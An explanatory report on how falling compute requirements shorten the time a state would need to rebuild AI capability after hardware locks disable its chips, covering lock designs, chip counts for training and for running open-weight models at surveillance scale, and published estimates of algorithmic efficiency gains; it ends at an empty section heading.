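# How algorithmic efficiency gains reduce the compute a state must rebuild

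## Locked AI chips, rebuild time and efficiency gains

Rebuild time is the number of months a state would need to regain a chosen AI capability on its own hardware after losing the use of AI chips that other parties can switch off. It matters for proposals to put hardware locks on advanced AI chips so that no single government could use them to seize power illegitimately. A government could still take physical possession of the data centres, but if the locks held, the chips would not run. It would then have to assemble unlocked chips from elsewhere, and the time this took would protect everyone else.

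The amount of hardware a state must assemble shrinks each year because researchers keep finding better algorithms and training data, which reduce the computation needed for a model of a given quality. A lock that would set a state back four years at today's requirement might therefore set it back much less. The size of the delay depends on how fast the requirement falls and whether a state with few or weak chips gets the full benefit of these improvements.

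### Training, inference and units of compute

AI developers first train a model and then deploy it. In training, computers run an algorithm over very large amounts of data to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. In deployment, the trained model produces outputs from new inputs, such as a user's question, a process called inference. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) note in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that one training run takes far more computing power ("compute") than one inference, although popular models handle so many requests that inference accounts for most AI compute overall. If a state that has lost its chips still holds a copy of a trained model's parameters, it needs only enough hardware to run the model. Otherwise it has to train one.

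Researchers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second.

AI chips differ in strength, so computing capacity is usually measured against the H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022 at about $34,000. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the AI research group Epoch AI, converts other chips into H100-equivalents by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform by the H100's figure, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, which runs on the company's own weaker Ascend chips, held about 81,000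 H100-equivalents in November 2026. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world total above 15 million in January 2026. The unit is based on paper specifications, and Epoch AI cautions that real performance can differ from them.

### Hardware locks and shared keys

Compute appeals to regulators because it is physical. A chip sits in one place and its owner can keep others from using it, unlike an algorithm or a trained model, which anyone can easily copy. The supply chain is also narrow. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips. A requirement to build locks into new chips would therefore fall on only a few firms.

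Governed compute means AI chips that work only with the continuing approval of one or more keyholders. A hardware lock is the mechanism, in or around the chip, that stops or limits the chip when they withhold approval. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes one design in detail. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, are spread across each chip, and each block controls a function the chip needs in order to work. When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to the keyholder, and the keyholder returns a signed licence valid only for that number. The block verifies the signature and then raises its allowance. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and the function stops when it reaches zero. Because each new licence requires a new random number, the owner cannot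 reuse an old licence.

This arrangement is suited to a seizure. A government in control of a building can shield it and cut its connections, so a remote "off" command might never arrive. Petrie's design doesn't need one, since the keyholders only have to stop signing. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which leaves time to repair a broken network link, and seized chips would presumably stop on a similar timescale. A state might still be able to break the locks. Petrie's design is mainly meant to resist a well-funded non-state group, and the paper treats a state that openly tries to unlock chips in its possession as the more ambitious case. The locks are also still proposals. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware mechanisms for feasibility and placed hardware-embedded enforcement among the least mature.

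A lock with a single keyholder would only shift the danger to that keyholder, who could run its own chips freely and switch off everyone else's. Several designs therefore allow for shared control. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal to put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a supervising processor, leaves open who sets the rules, which could be anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. Sastry and colleagues describe a version in which chips run a workload only after all the parties have cryptographically signed it. They compare it with permissive action links, the security systems that require more than one authorised person to unlock a nuclear weapon.

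The threats that shared control protects against depend on the voting rule. Suppose five parties hold keys. If a chip needs all five signatures, a government that seizes a data centre cannot run it without the other four, but any one party can also halt everyone's chips. If one signature is enough, no party can cut off another alone, but a government with its own key can keep using whatever it seizes. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses arrangements of both kinds. In one, chips accept new rules only if all or a large fraction of the participating states have signed them. In another, any one of several major states can issue an operating licence, so disabling an actor's chips takes a consensus. Shared control protects against a seizure of power only if the seizing government's own signature is not enough.

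Sastry and colleagues note that multiparty control could diffuse power by making it harder for anyone to act alone, but could also concentrate enormous power in each party with a right to block. They consider the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios.

Even an unbreakable lock covers only the chips that contain it. Aarne and Petrie expect large quantities of recent, unlocked AI chips to exist when the first locked ones appear. They point out that a state with its own chip industry could leave an agreement by resuming production of unlocked chips. They think this exit would be gradual and give others a chance to react. The rate at which a state could obtain unlocked chips varies from case to case, and the estimate takes it as an input.

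### Efficiency gains and effective compute

An efficiency gain is the factor by which better algorithms or data reduce the training compute needed for the same capability. If training a model took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP last year, and a new method produces an equally capable one with 2 × 10²⁴, the gain is 4. In a newsletter, Epoch AI represents capability as a line that rises with training compute. An improvement, such as more careful filtering of the training data, shifts the line to the left, and the efficiency gain is the size of the shift.

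A developer can also take the benefit in the other direction, by keeping the compute budget the same and training a better model. For this purpose researchers speak of effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency gain

After a cumulative ninefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, a developer can use 10²⁵ FLOP of physical compute to train a model that would once have taken 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

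The efficiency rate, g, is the efficiency gain per year. If g = 3, a third of the original compute suffices after one year and a ninth after two. At a constant rate the cumulative gain after y years is gʸ. A builder regains the old capability as soon as its effective compute equals the original requirement, C₀, which gives the first of the two relations behind the whole estimate:

requirement after y years = C₀ / gʸ

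The number of years can be a fraction. After six months at g = 3, the requirement has fallen by a factor of about 1.7, the square root of 3.

Epoch AI estimates that the required compute falls several-fold per year, but the rate is very uncertain, so g = 3 is only an illustrative round number. The formula also assumes that efficiency gains are equally large for small and large training runs, whereas Epoch AI notes that some improvements help large runs more. In that case, a builder with little compute would need more than C₀ / gʸ.

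Improvements in chip hardware are separate from g. Epoch AI finds that the raw performance of AI chips has grown roughly 1.6-fold per year since 2015. Faster chips reduce how many chips a builder needs, but they don't change the required FLOP. The estimate accounts for them in the state's chip supply.

Critics of compute-based governance have long cited efficiency gains as a weakness. Aarne and Petrie reply that the same advances usually make large training runs more productive too, so actors with more compute should stay ahead and can use their better models to build defences. They argue that governing the moving frontier will therefore likely be enough, without defending a fixed limit on capabilities. This is persuasive where security depends on who is ahead, but less reassuring when a government wants a fixed capability to use against its own population, because falling compute requirements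 bring that capability within reach even if others have something better.

### From training compute to a number of chips

A requirement in FLOP becomes a number of chips once the output of one chip is known. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues estimate training compute by multiplying training time, number of chips, peak speed and utilisation rate. Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Solving for the number of chips gives the second relation:

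chips needed = requirement / (FLOP per chip per month × months of training)

Nvidia reports a peak of 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second for the H100 in a 16-bit number format common in training, a figure cited in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data. At 40% utilisation, the chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or roughly 10²¹ FLOP per month.

The 40% is a reasonable assumption. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large distributed training runs at 30–50%, because memory bottlenecks and network delays slow the chips down. *Deep Ignorance* reports 56% on H100s. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady pretraining, the main phase of a training run, on Nvidia's much newer B300 chips, and 18% when the average includes the slow warm-up after restarts. At 21%, an H100 would deliver only about half of the 10²¹ FLOP, and a builder would need nearly twice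 as many chips. Using fewer bits for arithmetic would reduce the number of chips needed, since, as a rough rule, halving the precision doubles a chip's throughput.

For example, suppose a capability requires 10²⁶ FLOP today. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above this size. A state that allows three months for training needs 10²⁶ / (10²¹ × 3), or about 33,000 H100s. With g = 3, the numbers fall as follows.

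| Years from now | Training compute required (FLOP) | H100s needed | Chips needed if each is a third as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 33,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 | 33,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,700 | 11,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 3,700 |

The starting figure of 33,000 chips is about 0.2% of the world's stock in January 2026, and less than half of what the Huawei site in Inner Mongolia holds. A state could also manage with half as many chips by training for six months instead of three.

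The last column of the table shows the effect of weaker hardware. If nothing else differs, a chip a third as strong delivers a third of the FLOP per month, so the state needs three times as many chips. At g = 3, one year of efficiency gains cancels this increase. Huawei has made a similar trade in a system that links 384 Ascend 910C chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* reports that each chip has about a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell, and that Huawei more than makes up for this by using five times as many.

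However, other things are often not equal. Using more, weaker chips increases the traffic between them, which can lower utilisation. If utilisation fell from 40% to 20%, the state in the example would need six times as many chips as it would with H100s, rather than three times as many.

For the full estimate, an analyst first chooses a capability, which fixes C₀, and measures g. The analyst then checks whether the measured gains would reach a state with few or weak chips, including one cut off from foreign research, and corrects the compute requirement accordingly. The corrected requirement and the state's chip supply give a rebuild time in months, which the analyst uses to judge how long hardware safeguards can hold.

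## Choosing the capability the state is trying to regain

The starting requirement, C₀, depends on what the state wants its AI to do. An analyst has to decide whether the state needs a fixed level of capability or a model close to the best in the world, and whether it must train a new model or can run one it already has. Depending on the answers, the state might need a few dozen chips or more than a million.

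### A fixed level or the moving frontier

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given performance takes less investment to reach, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys higher performance. The paper's measure of efficiency covers cheaper chips as well as better algorithms. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

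The paper illustrates both effects with a large investor, a smaller company and an individual. In its example, a model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a certain level, and at first nobody can train such a model. As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to train one, then the smaller company, then the individual. By that time, the large investor's models perform far above the level needed for Capability X.

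Suppose a state's unlocked chips provide a ninth of the compute that the leading developer uses, and algorithmic efficiency triples every year for both (g = 3). The state can then train a model as good as today's best in two years, however much compute the leader adds, because that date depends only on the state's own compute and on g. If the leader's physical compute stays the same, the state remains two years behind the leader. If the leader also triples its physical compute every year, the state is three years behind by the fourth year.

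Sastry and colleagues describe this as the difference between absolute and relative capability. The compute needed for a particular level, such as that of GPT-4, falls over time, while the compute needed for a frontier model rises. How far efficiency gains undermine compute governance depends largely on which of the two matters. For a fixed level, the requirement is C₀ / gʸ, as before. A state that wants to match the frontier needs as much physical compute as the leader is using by then, because the leader has the same efficiency gains.

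A fixed level of capability can also be narrow, and narrow models often take little compute to train. Sastry and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes better than people can and took less than 10²³ FLOP to train. On the earlier assumptions, about 33 H100s could perform 10²³ FLOP in three months.

### When a lead protects others

Aarne and Petrie respond to falling compute requirements by arguing that better-equipped developers stay ahead and can build defences. This argument relies on the performance effect, and it is persuasive when the concern is a foreign rival. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a small lead can bring large benefits in zero-sum competition, where all the value comes from beating an opponent. In cybersecurity, a government with stronger models may find and repair weaknesses before a rival can exploit them with weaker models. A state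 that had rebuilt last year's capability would still be at a disadvantage.

Even between rivals, though, a lead does not always protect the leader. Pilz and colleagues note that some fields favour the attacker: a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Defences also take time to reach the people they protect. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). The model turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users, so the attacker needed only a model good enough to exploit the delay.

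The argument is weaker when a government uses AI to monitor or censor its own population. Once a model recognises faces, transcribes calls or flags messages well enough, a better one adds little. Pilz and colleagues call this a practical performance ceiling. They suggest that a weak language model in a content filter may already catch most harmful phrases, and they cite face recognition error rates as low as 1 in 1,000. Near such a ceiling, further efficiency gains help the leaders little but let others catch up.

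For some kinds of surveillance, current models may already be good enough. *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (Schneier, 2026) discusses a news article about intelligence officers who search huge amounts of video with plain descriptions, such as two men handing over a bag or a recently repainted vehicle. A European official whose country uses the technology said in the article that it can look for "behaviour, not objects".

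Domestic repression depends partly on the state's capability relative to its opponents'. Opponents might get help from abroad, including better models, and a seizure of power could involve fighting units that resist. But most people under surveillance have no frontier developer helping them. For surveillance and administration, it is more cautious to assume that the state needs a fixed level of capability, because that gives the shorter rebuild time.

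### Starting from an existing model

Pilz and colleagues first assume that actors can use only the models they train themselves. They then relax this assumption because developers may publish a model's weights (its parameters) and states may steal them. A government that seizes a data centre may also find weights there, because a hardware lock can stop the chips without erasing the stored files.

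Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the top open models total around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. Barnett regards verified deletion as an unsolved problem because even a developer that had erased every copy might be unable to prove it. An analyst can therefore seldom rule out that a state has kept a copy, although encryption might prevent the state from using it.

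A state can also download an open-weight model before it attempts anything, and nobody can take the file back. One of the most capable is Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026.

### Chips for one copy

Memory is the main constraint on running a single copy. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them stored in 4 bits. At 4 bits each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, but some parts of the model use more bits, and a user post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face puts the actual size at about 1.56 terabytes. The chips must hold all of this, plus working memory for the requests in progress. Eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, with 288 gigabytes each, provide 2.3 terabytes.

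vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a widely used program for running models, accordingly recommends eight B300s or eight of AMD's MI355X chips. With Nvidia's slightly older B200, the minimum is 16. For the H200, which is older still, NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* gives a recipe with 32 chips. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100 and more memory, so these count as 32 H100-equivalents. The earlier training example, with 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, took about 1,000 times as many.

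Compression can reduce the number further. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* stores most of the model's parameters in 2.5 bits each and fits on eight H200s, probably with some loss of quality. Newer models need not be larger, either. The cloud provider Spheron reports that the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is the same size and also runs on eight B300s.

Some efficiency gains do not lower this minimum. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it divides most of its parameters into groups, called experts, and uses only a few groups at a time. For each token (a short piece of text), it uses 16 of its 896 experts, or about 104 billion parameters in total. This greatly reduces the arithmetic, but the chips still need to hold all the experts because the next token may require different ones.

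### From one copy to mass surveillance

One copy can serve many requests at once, so the number of chips for a large task depends on throughput. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* measured 6,083 tokens per second per chip when each user receives 50 tokens per second. That is about 530 million tokens per chip per day. The state needs enough chips to hold at least one copy and enough to handle the work:

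chips needed = the larger of (chips for one copy) and (tokens per day / tokens per chip per day)

The measured rate is probably too high for surveillance. It comes from a test with coding agents and appears to count tokens read as well as tokens written. The vLLM team explains that an agent's next turn usually begins by repeating the previous prompt, and the software can reuse stored results for that part. Intercepted messages would mostly be new. Moonshot AI charges ten times as much for new input as for stored input, so the last column of the table assumes a tenth of the measured rate.

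| Task | Tokens per day | B300s at the measured rate | B300s at a tenth of that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review 4 million reports a year | 5.5 × 10⁷ | 8 | 8 |
| Read the messages of 50 million people | 5 × 10¹¹ | 950 | 9,500 |
| Watch 100 million cameras | 8.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.6 million | 16 million |

The scale in the first row is based on the US Treasury's financial-crime unit. According to Complex Systems' *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, the unit receives roughly 4 million reports of suspicious activity a year and reads almost none of them. At an assumed 5,000 tokens per report, a single copy of Kimi K3 could read them all and be idle most of the time. Much administrative work probably needs similarly little compute.

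To read everyone's messages, the state needs between 950 and 9,500 B300s if each of 50 million people produces 10,000 tokens a day. Since a B300 is more than twice as powerful as an H100, the upper figure is close to the hardware in the training example. At this scale, already having the weights saves the state the time and expertise that training takes, but not much hardware.

The camera row follows an estimate by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In a talk transcribed by CEO Interviews, he estimated that it would cost $30 billion to have AI look at one frame every ten seconds from each of 100 million US cameras. That would rent about 1.5 million B300s for a year at $2.26 per chip per hour, the lowest price SemiAnalysis lists. The table's figure of 1.6 million is close to this and assumes 1,000 tokens per frame. A state that had just lost its main chips could not assemble that many quickly.

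A government would economise on chips, for example by having a small model sort the material and pass only the suspicious part to a large one. If one frame in a hundred went to Kimi K3, the number of chips the large model needed for the camera work would fall to about 16,000 at the measured rate. Small models also improve quickly. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models able to run on consumer graphics chips matched the performance of frontier models within a year. The table's figures are therefore roughly an upper limit for these tasks, except where they require long reasoning.

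Other chips may do worse than their specifications suggest. In SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3*, the MI355X produced 1,622 tokens per second at the same speed per user, about a quarter of the B300's rate, although the two are comparable on paper. Less mature software may be one reason. A state with such chips could still run the model, since Moonshot AI tested it on chips from several vendors, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. But counting the state's chips in H100-equivalents could overstate the work they can do by several times.

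The amount of compute a state needs also depends on how fast the model must respond. Each B300 delivers 7,855 tokens per second in total when each user receives 30 tokens per second, but only 2,027 when each user receives 200. Surveillance can often use the slower setting, because an archive search can run overnight, but a cyberattack against an active defender may need the faster one.

### How fast running costs fall

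Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (*The Price of Progress*, 2025) measured how quickly a fixed level of performance becomes cheaper to use. They collected the lowest available prices for language models from April 2024 to November 2025 and calculated what it would cost to run each model through a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. They counted every token each model produced, because a newer model can be cheaper per token but cost more overall if it writes more. They then estimated how the price of achieving a given score changed over time.

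Among the models with the best scores for their price, the cost fell 5.3-fold per year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7-fold per year on competition mathematics. The paper summarises this as 5 to 10 times per year. On a benchmark of software repairs, the data were too sparse to show whether there was any progress.

Part of the fall in price comes from competition between sellers and from cheaper hardware, neither of which helps a state with a fixed stock of chips. To isolate algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which should carry little profit margin because any company can host them. They then divided the yearly fall in these models' prices by the yearly fall in hardware prices. The remaining gain was about threefold per year, at 3.2 on the science questions (90% confidence interval 1.5 to 6.8) and 3.3 on the mathematics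 (1.4 to 7.9).

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that the science figure is close to the rate for pretraining. This gives some support for using similar rates for training and inference, although prices measure efficiency less directly than FLOP counts do. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) models how far a fixed inference budget falls behind the best systems, and it treated the rate for inference as an open question.

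The threefold rate applies to the best-value models. Across all open-weight models, the adjusted figure for the science questions was 0.85, which means no measurable gain. Before any adjustment, prices fell 31-fold per year for the highest-scoring group of models but only 1.7-fold for the lowest-scoring group, and cheaper hardware could explain most of that smaller fall. A government content with a modest capability may already need little hardware, but it shouldn't expect that amount to keep falling by two thirds every year.

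In the camera example, estimating from falling prices instead of algorithmic gains shortens the timeline by years. Patel assumes that a capability becomes ten times cheaper every year, which would cut the B300s needed from 1.6 million to about 16,000 in two years. If the requirement fell threefold each year, the state would still need about 180,000 after two years and 20,000 after four.

Most of this gain probably comes from new models that reach an old score with less computation, thanks to better data, better designs or training on a stronger model's outputs. A state that keeps running the same weights benefits only from software improvements, though these can still be substantial. The vLLM team sped up Kimi K3 from 118 to 370 tokens per second for a single user, on 16 chips, by having a small model draft several tokens ahead and the large one check them together. The total output of a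 busy cluster may rise by less.

### Longer reasoning moves cost from training to inference

Many recent models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and they tend to do better when they write more. Unlike training, which is done once, this reasoning uses compute on every question. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two FLOP per active parameter for each token it writes, or about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token for Kimi K3. A 500-token answer takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP. Writing 50,000 tokens of reasoning first raises the total about 100-fold, and at 50 tokens per second the user waits about 17 minutes for the answer.

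Kimi K3 always reasons before it answers, at a low, high or maximum level of effort, and SemiAnalysis notes that Moonshot AI's published scores all come from the maximum. A state that chose its target from those scores would need enough compute for the longest reasoning. The table above allows only 1,000 tokens per frame, which is enough for a model to describe a picture but leaves little room to reason about it.

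The best models have become more expensive to use even as each fixed level of capability has become cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model through their benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold per year. In their example, inference becomes ten times cheaper but a 1% better result takes a hundred times more of it, so the best result costs ten times as much as before. About half of the measured progress on the science questions coincided with higher spending.

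A state without its main chips can use longer reasoning to make up for a weaker model, so it might reach its target with weights that would otherwise fall short. But each task then occupies the chips for longer, so the state can complete fewer tasks with a small stock. Writing about regulation, Barnett suggests that if dangerous results require a great deal of inference, perhaps only large clusters can produce them, and governments may already be watching those clusters. Locks on large clusters would therefore delay a state that needs long reasoning on millions of cases much more than one that needs it on a few hundred.

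Reasoning also increases the compute needed for training. In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model attempt many problems and strengthens whatever worked. Longer attempts take more compute.

### How far open-weight models trail

Whether a state has to train a model at all depends on how good the downloadable ones are. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, used an index from the company Artificial Analysis to track how far the best downloadable models trail closed models, whose weights are not released. The gap shrank from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months for recent models. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, judged that Kimi K3 had cut the gap from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five.

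Other measures show a longer lag. In May, Epoch AI reported an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its general index of capabilities. In cybersecurity, however, it found in October that the best open-weight model matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers may be tuning open models to the public tests, so the shortest estimates may understate the lag on unfamiliar work. For a state that cares about a particular task, the lag on that task is a better guide than a general average.

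Even ten months is short compared with the delays that hardware locks are supposed to create. If a state wants a general capability that closed models had by early 2026, it can probably download a suitable model today, and rebuilding takes as long as gathering the chips for inference. The state could not count on this for later targets, since developers might stop publishing their weights. It would have to train a model itself to match the newest closed systems or to gain a specialised capability that no available model offered.

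## Measuring how fast the required training compute falls

A state that has to train its own model needs a value for g, the factor by which the required training compute falls each year. Barnett cites published values ranging from 3 to 60. Over two years, the requirement would fall ninefold at the lower rate and 3,600-fold at the higher one. Barnett warns that if the requirement keeps falling, governments will probably lose the ability to control AI through compute at some point, for example once a single consumer graphics chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model.

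Nearly all estimates are observational, meaning researchers infer the rate from models already released. For each model they need a release date, a measure of capability and an estimate of training compute. Epoch AI explains that developers often keep the compute secret, and that most benchmarks are useful only briefly before the best models reach the top scores. Samples are therefore small, and the choice of method greatly affects the result.

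### Catch-up and frontier progress

Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to match a capability already reached. Researchers can observe it directly by comparing older and newer models with the same score. Frontier progress is the improvement that better algorithms and data bring to the best models at a given amount of compute. It is harder to measure because it depends on how well older methods would have worked at today's scale, which nobody has tested.

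Catch-up is probably the faster of the two. Once a strong model exists, other developers know that its capability is attainable, and they can train smaller models on its outputs, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but it does not by itself help the leading developer surpass that capability.

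The catch-up rate is the relevant one for a state that wants to regain a known capability, because someone has already reached it. The published rates come from developers who could freely use each other's papers and models, so they apply to a rebuilding state only if it has similar access.

### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

The simpler method starts with a fixed benchmark score. The researcher lists every model that has reached the score, then keeps the earliest one and each later one that used less training compute than every model before it. The training compute of these models, plotted by date on a logarithmic scale, should lie roughly along a straight line, and its slope gives the rate at which the required compute falls.

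The estimated pace depends heavily on the chosen score. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that it can vary by around a factor of ten for image classifiers. Early methods could reach an easy score with a moderate amount of extra compute, so later methods seem to save little. To reach a hard one, early methods might have needed an almost unlimited amount, so the savings look huge.

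*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies this method to language models from 2023 to 2025. Its author, Aaron Scher, who works on AI governance at MIRI, combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and drew a separate line for every fifth point on the index.

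For example, 22 models with usable compute estimates had reached 40 points. Six of them set a new low for training compute, the first in January 2025 and the last in September. The line fitted to these six falls by 1.22 orders of magnitude per year, a factor of about 16.5. However, the data cover less than eight months, during which the line falls only about sixfold, so the yearly rate is an extrapolation. The rate also depends heavily on individual models. When Scher removed one record-setter at a time and refitted the line, it ranged from a factor of 8.5 to roughly 17,000 a year.

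Across all levels, the rates ranged from 2.1 to about 30,000 per year, with a median of 16. A weighted average of the slopes, with weights Scher chose by judgement, gave 57, which he rounded to 60. He gave the lowest levels less weight because their lines start at GPT-4, which makes them too steep. GPT-4 is the first model in the data to reach those levels, but earlier models, probably trained with less compute, had already passed at least the lowest.

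Without the extreme rate at the 45-point level, the same weights would give an average of about 25 instead of 57. xAI had released Grok 3, which took a great deal of compute, about a week before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had come out first, Grok 3 would not have been on the line. Scher also considered other evidence and arrived at an overall estimate of 20 per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

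As a check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen team, which publishes unusually detailed accounts of its training. A common estimate of training compute is six FLOP per active parameter per training token. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters, and the team trained it on 18 trillion tokens. Adding 10% for later training stages gives 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. About seven and a half months later, the team released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which scored higher but took only 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. An 11-fold saving in that time is equivalent to about 46-fold per year.

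This supports a high rate, but Scher chose the pair expecting the newer model to be especially efficient because of its mixture-of-experts design. Another model in the same series, Qwen3-8B, was closer in capability to the older model and took more compute to train than Qwen3-30B-A3B. The pair therefore shows how fast the requirement can fall in a favourable case.

### Fitting a statistical model

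The other method uses every model in the sample, including those that set no record. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied it to more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. They measured how well each model predicted the next token in standard collections of text. The prediction error, called the loss, falls as a model gains parameters (N) and training data (D):

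loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

The constants A, B, α and β come from fitting the formula to the data. To include algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods have the same effect as a larger model and a larger dataset. In the formula they replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow at a constant rate over time t, in years:

effective N = N × e^(pt) and effective D = D × e^(qt)

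Training compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows by a factor of g = e^(p+q) per year. In the fit, the required compute halved about every 8 months, which corresponds to g ≈ 2.7.

The uncertainty was large and grew between versions. In the preprint, the 95% interval for the halving time was about 5 to 14 months, which means the required compute fell by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 per year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same yearly range, from a 2024 study. In the NeurIPS version, Ho and colleagues reported a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or a factor of 1.5 to 64 per year. The data end in 2023 and cover only pretraining, so the result is best read as a description of past progress.

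How well a model predicts text is only a rough guide to what it can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore places 179 models on one capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. In the paper's statistical model, a score depends on the difference between an AI model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty, and the expected score is 50% when the two are equal. Because many models share some benchmarks, the scale can be used to compare an old model with a new one even if nobody has run both on the same benchmark.

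They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the same family, which share a training recipe. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. They used this value to calculate b for the other models and found that it rose by 0.297 per year among frontier models. That rise reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

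Small differences in k change this result greatly. With the same yearly rise in b, the Llama 3.1 family's k of 0.12 would make g about 12, while Llama 2's k of 0.20 would make it about 4.4. A lower k implies that compute contributed less to the observed improvement and algorithms contributed more. Ho and colleagues doubted the Llama 3.1 value but had no strong reason to exclude it, and their full range for g across the families was 1 to 50.

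They also tried other methods on the same data, with central results from 2.7 to 20. The main difficulty is that newer models have both more compute and better algorithms, so the two effects are hard to separate. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020.

| Estimate | Method | Rate per year (g) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
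| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Statistical model of text prediction | 2.7 | 1.5–64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Statistical model, k from Llama families | 6 | 1–50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Statistical model, k from all models | 2.7 | 1.1–6.5 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Single regression on compute and date | 20 | 7–40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Lines, median across levels | 10 | 2–400 |
| Scher, 2025 | Lines, median across levels | 16 | 2.1–30,000 |
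| Scher, 2025 | Overall judgement | 20 | 2–200 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Overall judgement | 10 | 2–50 |

Some of the ranges in the table are statistical intervals. The ranges for the lines show the spread between capability levels, and those in the last two rows are 80% intervals based on judgement.

The last row comes from a February 2026 newsletter by Anson Ho, a lead author of both statistical studies. The estimate covers all training compute, including the stages after pretraining, and Ho stresses that it is a rough guess. He also points out that a rate of 10 looks strange over a long period. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so the rate would imply about a millionfold gain, yet their designs are fairly similar. Ho thinks that better training data explain much of the difference, along with a few innovations whose benefit grows with the size of the training run.

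### Outlier models

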